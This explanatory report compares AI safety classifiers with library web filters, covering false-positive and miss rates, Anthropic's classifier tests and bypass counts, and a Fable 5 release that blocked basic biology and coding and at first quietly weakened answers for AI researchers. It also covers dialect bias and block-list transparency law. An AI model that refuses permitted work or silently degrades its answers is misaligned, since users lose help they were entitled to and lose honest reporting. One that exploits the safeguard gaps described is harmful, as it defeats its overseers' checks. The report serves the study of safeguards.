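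The classifiers' ranking also changes from one dataset to another. WildGuard flagged the fewest prompts in WildChat and XSTest but the most in Alpaca, while YuFeng-XGuard flagged the fewest in Alpaca and OR-Bench. A company that looked only at XSTest would choose WildGuard, even though it flagged 29 times as many OR-Bench prompts as YuFeng-XGuard.

The WildChat figures may be too high. Wu and colleagues used only the prompts that WildChat's creators had labeled safe, which implies that some prompts were not labeled safe. If the Alibaba test included some of those prompts, some of its flags were correct. But in the *TRACE* test, PolyGuard flagged about 9 percent even of the prompts labeled safe.

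Scoring answers produced fewer false alarms than scoring prompts. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 3.9 percent of WildChat answers and WildGuard flagged 1.4 percent, about a quarter of their rates for prompts. A worrying question often gets a harmless answer, so an operator who scores only answers would interrupt fewer people, but would also have to let the model start answering dangerous questions. That risk is smaller if the classifier reacts quickly, and Alibaba's system raised 86 percent of its correct alarms within the first tenth of the answer.

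Misses varied just as much. On two sets of biology questions that both count as dangerous, Qwen3Guard-Gen had an F1 of 0.085 on WMDP and 0.951 on the other. WMDP consists of exam questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and many people would not call such a question harmful in itself. The low score may therefore reflect WMDP's rule for what counts as dangerous more than the classifier's performance. The choice of rule mattered as much in EFF's filter study.

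### Conversations that had already gone wrong

Most tests use prompts that researchers wrote or selected. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with more than 700 reports of chatbots embarrassing or harming the organizations that ran them, and found 68 with enough of the conversation on record. They then rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation to remove the problem, giving them 68 harmful conversations and 68 safe versions.

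They tested ten moderation systems and, for comparison, three general-purpose language models with instructions to act as moderators:

| System | Harmful conversations missed (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 16 (24%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | 21 (31%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 30 (44%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 35 (51%) | 1 (1%) |
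| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 39 (57%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 39 (57%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 44 (65%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60 (88%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 61 (90%) | 0 |
| *GPT-4o as moderator* | 7 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator* | 8 (12%) | 3 (4%) |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderator* | 17 (25%) | 2 (3%) |

The percentages in the last column differ from those in the paper because its "FPR" column shows the wrong-block share, which is the number of wrongly flagged conversations divided by the number of all flagged ones. For LLM Guard, that share is 40 percent (35 of 87), but the false-positive rate is 51 percent (35 of 68). For ShieldGemma, the share is 33 percent and the false-positive rate is 18 percent. Finnell's figures for missed pornography had a similar flaw.

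The high miss rates don't mean that these products fail at their intended jobs. Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of the incidents, and a system that looks for insults or threats can't check whether a chatbot has invented a discount. The three general-purpose models had an advantage because their instructions listed the study's ten kinds of harm. GPT-4o had also drafted the safe versions of the conversations, which may have made it less likely to flag them.

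The method also favored systems that could score only one message at a time. In harmful conversations, flagging a message from either the user or the chatbot counted as a success. In safe conversations, Le Jeune and colleagues checked only the chatbot's messages, although many of the users' messages were still provocative. An operator that also screens prompts would get more false alarms than the table shows. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

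Llama Guard's most common type of error depended on the test. In *RealHarm*, it mostly missed harm. Wu and colleagues tested it a year later and found far more false alarms than misses. The two studies probably used the same version, because *RealHarm* cites the documentation for Llama Guard 2. The classifier's F1 score in the later study implies that it flagged roughly half or more of the safe prompts. ShieldGemma also mostly missed harm in *RealHarm* and mostly raised false alarms in the later study.

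Neither test shows that Llama Guard 2 is strict or lenient in general. One measured how well it found false statements and broken promises, which its rules did not cover, and the other used prompts from a safety test mixed with ordinary chat. Cyber Patrol's results similarly varied with the choice of pages.

Some findings are consistent across tests. YuFeng-XGuard had the best average score for answers in both *TRACE* and *PGuard*. Alibaba makes YuFeng-XGuard and wrote *PGuard*, but Wu and colleagues, who wrote *TRACE*, work at a Saudi university and an oil company. Published tests can therefore help someone choose a classifier, but running the candidates on a sample of their own traffic would help more.

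### Anthropic's two refusal figures

Few companies report how often their classifiers flag real traffic. Anthropic has published two figures, but they are not a simple before-and-after comparison.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported in its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* that adding the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from its chatbot. The increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

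The second figure comes from a shadow test, which records what a system would have blocked without blocking it. Anthropic ran its newer classifiers this way on live traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, and they flagged 0.05 percent of all queries. This figure does not measure the increase over refusals the model would have made anyway.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent "on harmless queries" and an 87 percent drop from the original system. Both descriptions are slightly inaccurate. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, and the paper does not report how many were harmless. The 87 percent figure compares 0.05 percent with the original system's 0.38 percent, but Anthropic measured the two rates differently.

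The follow-up paper has a better comparison, a system of the older design that flagged 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions flagged even less than the final version, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The final version's main advantage over them is that it needs about an eighth of the computing power of the more efficient of the two.

The 0.05 percent figure is still useful as an upper limit. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even if every flagged query was harmless, the false-positive rate could hardly have been higher. This limit is far below the 5 to 15 percent of WildChat prompts that the classifiers in Alibaba's test flagged. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the others also cover hate speech, crime, sex and much else. Anthropic set the thresholds of several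 versions to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat. As with the Kaiser settings, the number of forbidden topics greatly affects how much gets blocked.

Anthropic reports how often its classifiers missed when people and software tried to get forbidden answers. In an automated test in 2025, 4.4 percent of 10,000 attempts succeeded with the classifiers on, compared with 86 percent without them. For later versions, the company paid outside testers and counted serious failures, defined as methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in 198,000 against the newest.

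The newest system's rate is about a quarter of the older one's, but it is based on a single failure, which is weak evidence. The newest system's true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the older system's 0.019. These rates also don't measure what share of harmful requests gets through, since most attempts by testers fail for various reasons.

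### What 500 blocks in a million would mean

At 0.05 percent, a system blocks 500 of every million exchanges. How many of those blocks are mistakes depends on the base rate, which Anthropic's figures don't reveal. The numbers of harmful exchanges in this table are therefore assumptions, and the table also assumes that the system catches all of them:

| Harmful exchanges per million (assumed) | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Wrong-block share |
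|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 490 | 98% |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

If the system caught only half of 100 harmful exchanges, the wrong-block share would be 90 percent instead of 80.

A broader classifier that flagged 5.47 percent of prompts, as WildGuard did on WildChat, would block 54,700 prompts per million. If about 1,000 prompts per million were harmful, the same 98 percent of its blocks could be wrong, but it would interrupt more than a hundred times as many people.

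### Where the comparison with web filters breaks down

A web filter looks up stored labels, but a moderation classifier scores each new text, and some classifiers now score an answer together with the question. Anthropic tested this change in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Serious failures fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, and the share of traffic flagged fell from 0.073 to 0.038 percent. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both figures, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Some of the gain may have come from using a larger model to score the answers, which increased the system's computation by 50 percent.

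More context can't settle every case. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and the conversation may contain nothing that distinguishes them. Several products in the *RealHarm* test scored only the last message or the last turn, so they would miss a problem that developed over a longer exchange.

The company that runs a chatbot can see all of its traffic, whereas Tacoma's library log recorded only the blocks. The company can review samples of both blocked and allowed exchanges and test a new classifier in a shadow run before it affects users.

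Random samples work well for estimating wrong blocks, but not for finding rare misses. If 10 exchanges in a million were harmful and the classifier missed all of them, a reviewer who read 100,000 allowed exchanges would expect to find one. It makes more sense to review exchanges that scored just below the threshold, or to rescan the traffic with a stronger classifier. Anthropic rescans traffic with classifiers that are too slow or costly to run during a conversation. Rescanning finds only the misses that the stronger classifier can detect.

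Outsiders can test classifiers that anyone can download, much as Edelman tested commercial filters. But they can't measure the base rate or the errors in a company's own traffic, so they depend on what the company publishes.

Users can also reword a blocked question and try again within seconds, so a miss rate measured on a fixed set of prompts understates how often determined users get past a classifier. Websites seldom adapted to filters in this way, since the owner of a commercial pornography site in 2001 wanted it to be easy to find.

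When Anthropic tested its classifiers publicly in February 2025, 339 participants got past them on at least one of eight questions, and together they made more than 300,000 attempts. None of them succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four had by the end of the seventh. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them or investigated the most persistent users.

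Someone whose harmless question is blocked, such as a student, may also get an answer by rewording it. A fixed test may therefore overstate the harm from wrong blocks and understate the number of misses.

The largest difference is how much harm a miss can do. The pages that CIPA covers might upset a child, but detailed help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. Under the blocking rule, even 49 wrong blocks for each correct one, as in the first row of the table, would be worthwhile if one dangerous answer is more than 49 times as bad as one interrupted conversation. That condition is easy to accept for weapons capable of mass killing.

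This argument justifies an operator's strict threshold for weapons, but not the use of the same threshold for insults or unlicensed financial advice. Hardly anyone would interrupt 49 harmless conversations to prevent one crude joke. Blocking also has less benefit when the chatbot would have refused anyway.

### Exchanges that no classifier scored

The rates given so far apply only when the classifier runs and the system acts on its output. If a share c of harmful exchanges reaches a classifier with miss rate M, the miss rate of the whole system is 1 − c(1 − M). For example, if 80 percent of harmful exchanges reach a classifier that misses 5 percent of them, the whole system misses 24 percent.

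Small software faults can let flagged output through. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that during Anthropic's first round of outside testing, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent success turned out to depend on this error.

A much larger gap appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which Constantin (2026) discusses in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

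The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in the report's words. A reviewer who looked only at the classifier's records would have found no sign of a problem. By the report's own account, outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and someone planning an attack could probably have been hired.

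Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. If those 62 are the only suspicious ones, harmful use was very rare, at about one transcript for every two million exchanges. But the search also has a miss rate. The classifiers' accuracy did not affect any of the 133 million exchanges.

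Other gaps are deliberate, such as when Anthropic exempts some users from its output classifiers after staff have checked their organization, policy compliance and information security. Like a librarian turning off the filter for an adult, this spares them wrong blocks, but if staff approve the wrong user, no output classifier will stop a harmful answer.

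## Which subjects and whose language do AI classifiers block by mistake?

Sex education and gay and lesbian sites share words with pornography, which is partly why web filters blocked them more often than news or children's pages. Moderation classifiers make related mistakes when they flag harmless text that names a minority group or repeats a slur, although larger models tend to do this less than small ones. The most conspicuous wrong blocks in 2026 were about biology. Anthropic released a model that would not explain the cell membrane, because the company had deliberately blocked a wide range of biology topics.

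### Repeating a stereotype to reject it

The sentence "Pagans are superficial" uses a stereotype, while "It's unfair to call pagans superficial" only mentions it. Both contain the same key words, so a classifier that relies on those words will flag both.

Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues at IBM trained a small classifier to detect social bias in chatbot answers, but it flagged far too many harmless ones (*When in Doubt, Cascade*, 2024). They first blamed the long, evasive style of the chatbot, Meta's Llama 2. Then they noticed that many of the flagged answers were correcting a prejudice, with the words "It is not accurate to say that" followed by a stereotype.

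To fix this, they had a language model write pairs of statements, one biased and one harmless, about some 50 kinds of prejudice. After removing duplicates they had more than 300,000 statements, and they trained a new detector on these alone. They tested it on 5,198 hateful statements and 5,198 replies that argued against them:

| Classifier | Harmless replies flagged | Hateful statements missed |
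|---|---|---|
| IBM's first detector | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| New detector, trained on pairs | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Both, flagging only if they agree | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.8% | 16.6% |

The new detector had fewer false alarms and fewer misses, which a change of threshold could not have achieved. Requiring both detectors to agree removed a few more false alarms but doubled the new detector's misses. These false-alarm rates apply only to replies to hate speech, which are about the hardest harmless text for such a classifier to judge correctly. The rates would presumably be much lower on ordinary conversation.

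Meta's Llama Guard models are more than 60 times the size of IBM's detectors and were much better at recognizing rebuttals. But Llama Guard 2 was mainly more lenient than its predecessor. It flagged a fifth as many harmless replies and missed three times as many hateful statements.

OpenAI's models showed a similar shift in a smaller test by Gligorić and colleagues, also from 2024, which used 180 texts, apparently half of them hateful. According to figures reproduced by Nagireddy and colleagues, an early GPT-3.5 model flagged 23 of 90 harmless replies, while GPT-4 flagged 8. GPT-4 missed 18 of the hateful texts, and the older model missed 12. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in total (26 instead of 35), but its additional misses offset some of the drop in false alarms.

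Some newer classifiers handle harmless prompts with alarming words well, as YuFeng-XGuard did in Alibaba's test on OR-Bench, but others still flagged many of the same prompts.

### How a word becomes a shortcut

Classifiers learn these mistakes from their training examples. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon and colleagues, 2018) found that on Wikipedia's discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

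Suppose there are 10,000 comments and 1,000 of them are toxic. Then 50 comments contain the word, and 30 of those are toxic. A classifier that looked at nothing else would correctly give a comment with "gay" in it a 60 percent chance of being toxic, six times the average. The general rule is:

odds of harm given the word = odds of harm × [share of harmful texts with the word ÷ share of harmless texts with the word]

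In the example, the odds that a comment is toxic start at 1 to 9. The word appears in 3 percent of the toxic comments and in 20 of the 9,000 harmless ones, or 0.22 percent. Seeing the word therefore multiplies the odds by 13.5, which brings them to 3 to 2.

A classifier trained on messages where people often used a word as an insult learns to treat that word as a sign of an insult. This association is accurate for the training messages, but it causes mistakes when the classifier scores messages from a support group where nearly everyone uses the word to describe themselves.

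IBM's pairs lower the fraction in brackets to about 1. Both halves of a pair usually name the same group, so the name is about as common in harmless examples as in biased ones, and the classifier has to rely on some other difference. This may explain more of IBM's improvement than the distinction between use and mention does, because some of the harmless statements never repeat the stereotype. For instance, the harmless statement paired with "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" just describes pagans as having different values and priorities.

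Balanced examples don't help if the labels are wrong, and wrong labels seem to be part of the problem with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Some of the bias came from the people who labeled the tweets. Labelers were less likely to judge a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

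Those classifiers are old, but commercial services still had similar faults in 2025. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries, drawn from four datasets, to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many rebuttals of hate speech and too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQ+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hate speech in coded language, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQ+ people. Keyword filters likewise blocked harmless material and missed harmful material.

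Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, are even harder to classify because the same sentence can be affectionate from one speaker and abusive from another. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn et al., 2024) tested five language models on texts built from 109 templates in which LGBTQ+ slurs were not derogatory. Gender-queer annotators had judged how harmful each text would be, depending on who wrote it. The models did worst on texts that suggested the writer was someone the slur targets, where their F1 scores were at most 0.24.

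The models made mistakes even though those texts included a clue to the writer's identity. An operator's classifier often has no such clue, and asking users to state their sexuality or race before they can write freely would be a poor remedy.

### Word lists inside AI systems

Plain word lists are also still in use. Developers have used them to choose the text a model learns from, so a list can affect a model's answers before anyone uses the model.

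The best-known case is C4, a huge collection of web pages Google assembled to train language models. Google dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad words", many of them sexual. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated each page's dialect with software and found that the list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. The paper also grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by content. Only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups, while others concerned science, medicine, health, law or politics.

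Removing a whole page from the training data because of one word is like a web filter blocking all of Salon because of one column. It affects readers less directly, since a model can still learn about contraception from the remaining pages. But users can't appeal the page's removal.

Other lists act on what users type or what a model writes. Midjourney's ban on "cervix" applies to prompts. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also stopped at a few other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false statements the chatbot had made about him. Blocking a name can keep a model from repeating a libel, but it also blocks output that names anyone else who shares it.

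Lists are still used because they need little computing power and are predictable. A lawyer who needs a particular name never to appear can ensure that with a list, whereas a classifier can only make it unlikely. Blocking a single name does little damage, but the damage grows quickly when the list contains common words.

### What Claude Fable 5 would not answer

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers for subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request in the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

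Reporters at The Verge soon tested Claude Fable 5. A Chinese account of their test, 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), lists questions that the model would not answer, including what a cell membrane is, what causes hay fever and how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?", and it described the explosive TNT without explaining how to make it. Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly all the questions that Fable 5 would not.

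An outside test put numbers on the problem. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for AI models:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
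| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes after an environmental change that favors the tallest. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions themselves did not cause the errors.

The test's overall false-positive rate of 36 percent (43 of 120) depends on the mix of subjects, and would have been lower with more philosophy questions. The finding that school biology was blocked more often than virology is also uncertain, because a gap of four questions between samples this small would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, which is strong evidence that it would have blocked most other school biology questions too, and the contrast with mathematics is too large to be due to chance.

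These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent of sessions, because a low average can include users with much higher rates. If all biology sessions and no others triggered a switch, and they made up 3 percent of the total, the average would be 3 percent, but the rate for a student who asked only about biology would be 100 percent. We also can't directly compare Anthropic's session figure with the 0.05 percent of queries that its narrower weapons classifiers flagged six months earlier, because a session contains many queries. If a typical session had ten queries and flags were independent, flagging 0.05 percent of queries would affect about 0.5 percent of sessions.

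AI researchers complained that Fable 5 also restricted some work on building advanced language models, and that at first it gave weakened answers without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Although that share is small, the restriction mostly affected one profession. Two days after the launch, the company replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model.

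The classifiers also interfered with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1 percent and the less capable Opus 5 scored 26.9 percent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5 got a zero on every task in which the classifiers intervened, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

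### A wide rule or an inaccurate classifier?

Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The block on the giraffe question seems to reflect that choice, though it looks like a classic keyword error, in which a classifier reacts to biological words and ignores the purpose. The tester drew roughly the latter conclusion.

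Blocking the giraffe question was correct under that rule. It was a mistake only under the narrower rule Anthropic was aiming for, which is to block biology that could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic applies the narrower rule when it calls such blocks false positives. EFF's error rates for school filters also depend on which rule defines a mistake.

The results of Anthropic's fix suggest that the wide rule was the main cause. Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches fell by about 85 percent. If the classifier had been unable to tell a school lesson from weapons research, it would not have improved so much in two months.

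The same figure gives a rough error rate for the launch version. If the new classifier still caught everything the August rule covers, at least 85 percent of the earlier biology switches were for material that the rule allows. Anthropic checked only that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use content, which has both good and bad uses. Anthropic did not report how often the new version misses such content, so some of the 85 percent could be harmful requests that now get through.

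In August, Anthropic described the figure as a drop in all biology-related switches, but in its later announcement of Fable 5.1 it described the figure as a drop in how often the classifiers fired on harmless elementary and medical questions. These would be the same number only by coincidence, and Anthropic did not say in either account how often the classifiers fire now.

### Routine coding and a wide safety margin

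In cybersecurity, mistaken blocks became more common before they became less common. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic suspended both models and restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

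The company uses what it calls a "safety margin": it knowingly sets the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request that looks slightly safer than usual is still blocked. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic has also published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifier should block and allow, which most filter vendors never did. The list forbids ransomware and tools for stealing data. It allows writing secure code, debugging, studying past vulnerabilities and analyzing malware for defense, so blocking any of these is overblocking by the company's own rule. A middle group covers low-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems, and the classifier still blocked "a large fraction" of them. An outsider could use this list to build a proper test. The 15 exam questions on computer security fall under education,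 so the zero in that row is what the rule requires, but it does not show whether the classifier blocks debugging.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that files, web search results and the model's memory can trigger a block, as well as the user's latest message. Similarly, GoGuardian flagged students for words hidden in a page's code. A programmer whose project folder contains an old security report could see the model switch without having asked about security. Scanning files still makes sense, because an attacker could put the harmful part of a request in one.

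Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards on September 1. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. Allowing a task reduces blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate, just as switching off a web filter's tobacco category does. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the drop came from the rule change.

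By September, biology and cybersecurity seem to have switched places. Anthropic's help page lists biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The list uses Anthropic's own definition of a false positive, which excludes blocked questions about drug design.

### When is closeness to danger a good enough reason?

Anthropic argues for caution first because good and bad research can look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Someone planning an attack can describe their work as ordinary research, so a classifier that allows every request with an innocent explanation will allow some that help with attacks.

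The company also has evidence that its model would help such a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove that the model makes up for missing expertise, and Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for designing new weapons. But Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and an error could lead to a great many deaths.

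This is good evidence for blocking research-level virology and molecular design, which Fable 5 still passes to a less capable model. It doesn't show that a question about hay fever is dangerous, and the company doesn't claim that it does. The company defends the wider block by saying that it had no classifier that could reliably separate such questions from the research-level work, and that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Retraining did take until August, so the company seems to have been honest about the delay. Most users never asked about biology and were better off with the earlier release.

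Switching to a less capable model also reduces the harm of a wrong block. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the added harm is only what Fable 5's answer provides beyond the other model's. If it wrongly blocks a harmless one, the user loses only what Fable 5 would have done better. For a question about hay fever, both harms are close to zero. A doctor with a difficult clinical question loses more. So do developers who use the model through its programming interface, where blocked requests don't switch to another model unless the developer sets that up. Without that switch, a single blocked request can halt an automated job.

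The case for July's stricter cybersecurity classifier is much weaker. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, so by the company's own account the technique gave attackers nothing new. The stricter classifier interrupted programmers more often, and its clearest benefit was helping to get the model back online.

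Capability is a better guide to how strict a classifier should be than subject matter alone. Anthropic seems to apply this principle when it compares models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without switching because the company considers it less dangerous in that field. Applying the same reasoning within Fable 5 would have let questions about the cell membrane through from the start, if the company had been able to train the classifier in time.

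A better classifier may not be enough for professional biologists, because a request to redesign a virus for gene therapy can be identical to an attacker's. The operator therefore has to know something about the person asking. Anthropic has begun to give vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits for their field. When Anthropic announced the program in September, only a set of US organizations could use the model.

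## Can users find out about a wrong block and have it reversed?

In 2001, a library patron who ran into a wrong block saw a denial screen, but the owner of the blocked site usually didn't find out. The United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that vendors generally did not tell owners about a block, although they would consider a request from an owner who learned of it. Corrections therefore depended on someone noticing the error and asking for a fix, both of which were difficult.

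### Why errors stayed hidden

Three of the vendors in the CIPA trial treated their lists of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses as trade secrets. N2H2's lawyer joined the trial to object to testimony that might reveal the company's secrets, and objected several times. Most vendors had a checker on their websites where anyone could look up one address at a time. A site's owner could use it to check that site, but nobody could use it to see everything a vendor had filed under "Sex".

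Vendors also described each category in only a sentence or two, without examples, according to Houghton-Jan's *Internet Filtering*, a guide for librarians that strongly opposes filters. Even a patron who knew which category a blocked site was in would have had trouble telling whether the vendor had made a mistake or defined the category broadly. Among school districts, Rockwood had a block page that left it unclear whether the law or the district was responsible, and ten of the 26 districts that The Markup asked for block records released none.

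### The right to decrypt a block list

For six years, US copyright law had an exception for researchers who wanted to read the block lists. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from breaking encryption or other technical locks that control access to a copyrighted work, and a block list can be copyrighted as a compilation. Publishing parts of a list to criticize it could be fair use, but decrypting it first would violate the act unless an exemption applied. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress.

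In the first round, the U.S. Copyright Office (2000) recommended only two exemptions, one of them for lists of websites blocked by filters. Commenters said they had no other way to get the lists, and nobody contradicted them. One commenter cited an injunction against people who had written a program to decrypt such a list. The exemption covered the act of decrypting, but the law separately bans distributing decryption tools, so a researcher who decrypted a list still faced legal risk in sharing the program.

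Filter companies opposed the exemption in 2003, arguing that their online checkers were enough and that the exemption might also expose antivirus and spam software. The Register, Peters (2003), sided with the researchers again in *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights in RM 2002-4*, mainly on the evidence of Seth Finkelstein, who represented himself. She thought looking up about a hundred addresses was a superficial test when the Web had millions. She excluded antivirus, firewall and spam lists from the exemption, but widened it to cover blocked IP addresses and single pages as well as whole websites.

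Peters accepted that very few people had the skill or motivation to decrypt a list, but reasoned that they were enough because everyone else could read what they found. She also saw little harm in publishing the lists, since a filter still blocks a site when everyone knows it is listed. One vendor had posted blocked addresses as advertising, to show that it caught sites a competitor missed. The Supreme Court had upheld CIPA four months earlier, partly because patrons could ask to have the filter turned off. Peters argued that patrons needed to know about filter errors to decide whether to ask.

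The U.S. Copyright Office (2006) refused to renew the exemption, and it did not need proof that publishing the lists had hurt a vendor. Supporters had relied on the evidence from 2003 and argued that the exemption had done no harm, but the rules require new facts each time. There was also no evidence that anyone had used the exemption in the previous three years. The Office called this "not necessarily fatal", so even a modest amount of fresh evidence might have saved the exemption.

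Researchers could still measure errors after losing the exemption. Edelman had found thousands of suspect blocks by running addresses through the products, without decrypting anything, and Stark, Rowe and King later used similar methods. But a full list can reveal patterns that a sample might miss. In the Camdenton case, the school's filter used a free list, so the judge could trace the filter's bias to how the list was built. If the list had been encrypted, the plaintiffs would have had to test sites one at a time.

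Researchers asked for a similar exemption for generative AI in 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for the right to get around access controls on AI platforms to study their biases and publish the methods and results. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption, but the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her as saying that the problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from the copyright law.

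Perlmutter had a point. A filter's list came with software that the customer installed, so a researcher with permission to decrypt the list could do so on their own computer. An AI company usually runs its classifier on its own servers and can close a researcher's account even if copyright law allows the research. A useful right to test these systems would have to restrict what the company can do to the tester, and the Copyright Office has no power to impose that restriction.

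The case for secrecy is also stronger for AI than for web filters, because someone who knows exactly which phrases trigger a classifier can avoid them, while a pornography site on a published block list stays blocked. This is a good reason to keep a weapons classifier's inner workings private, but a weaker reason to hide the rules it is supposed to follow. Anthropic has published such rules for its cybersecurity classifier.

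### How quickly vendors fixed mistakes

The largest known batch of corrections came from publicity. Within five months after Edelman posted a list of blocks he suspected were wrong, Cyber Patrol had reversed nearly all of its blocks on the list, and N2H2 and Websense had each reversed some of theirs. Patrons and site owners did not have to request these corrections one by one. But Edelman had tested only 500,000 of roughly two billion pages, and the trial court concluded that the filters wrongly blocked many times the number of pages he had found.

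Rowe and King tried to measure how long British internet providers took to unblock a site. Their software recorded when a site was first blocked and when it next loaded. For each of the eight filters they examined, most intervals between the two were longer than 45 days, and the distribution for Vodafone had a peak at 150 days.

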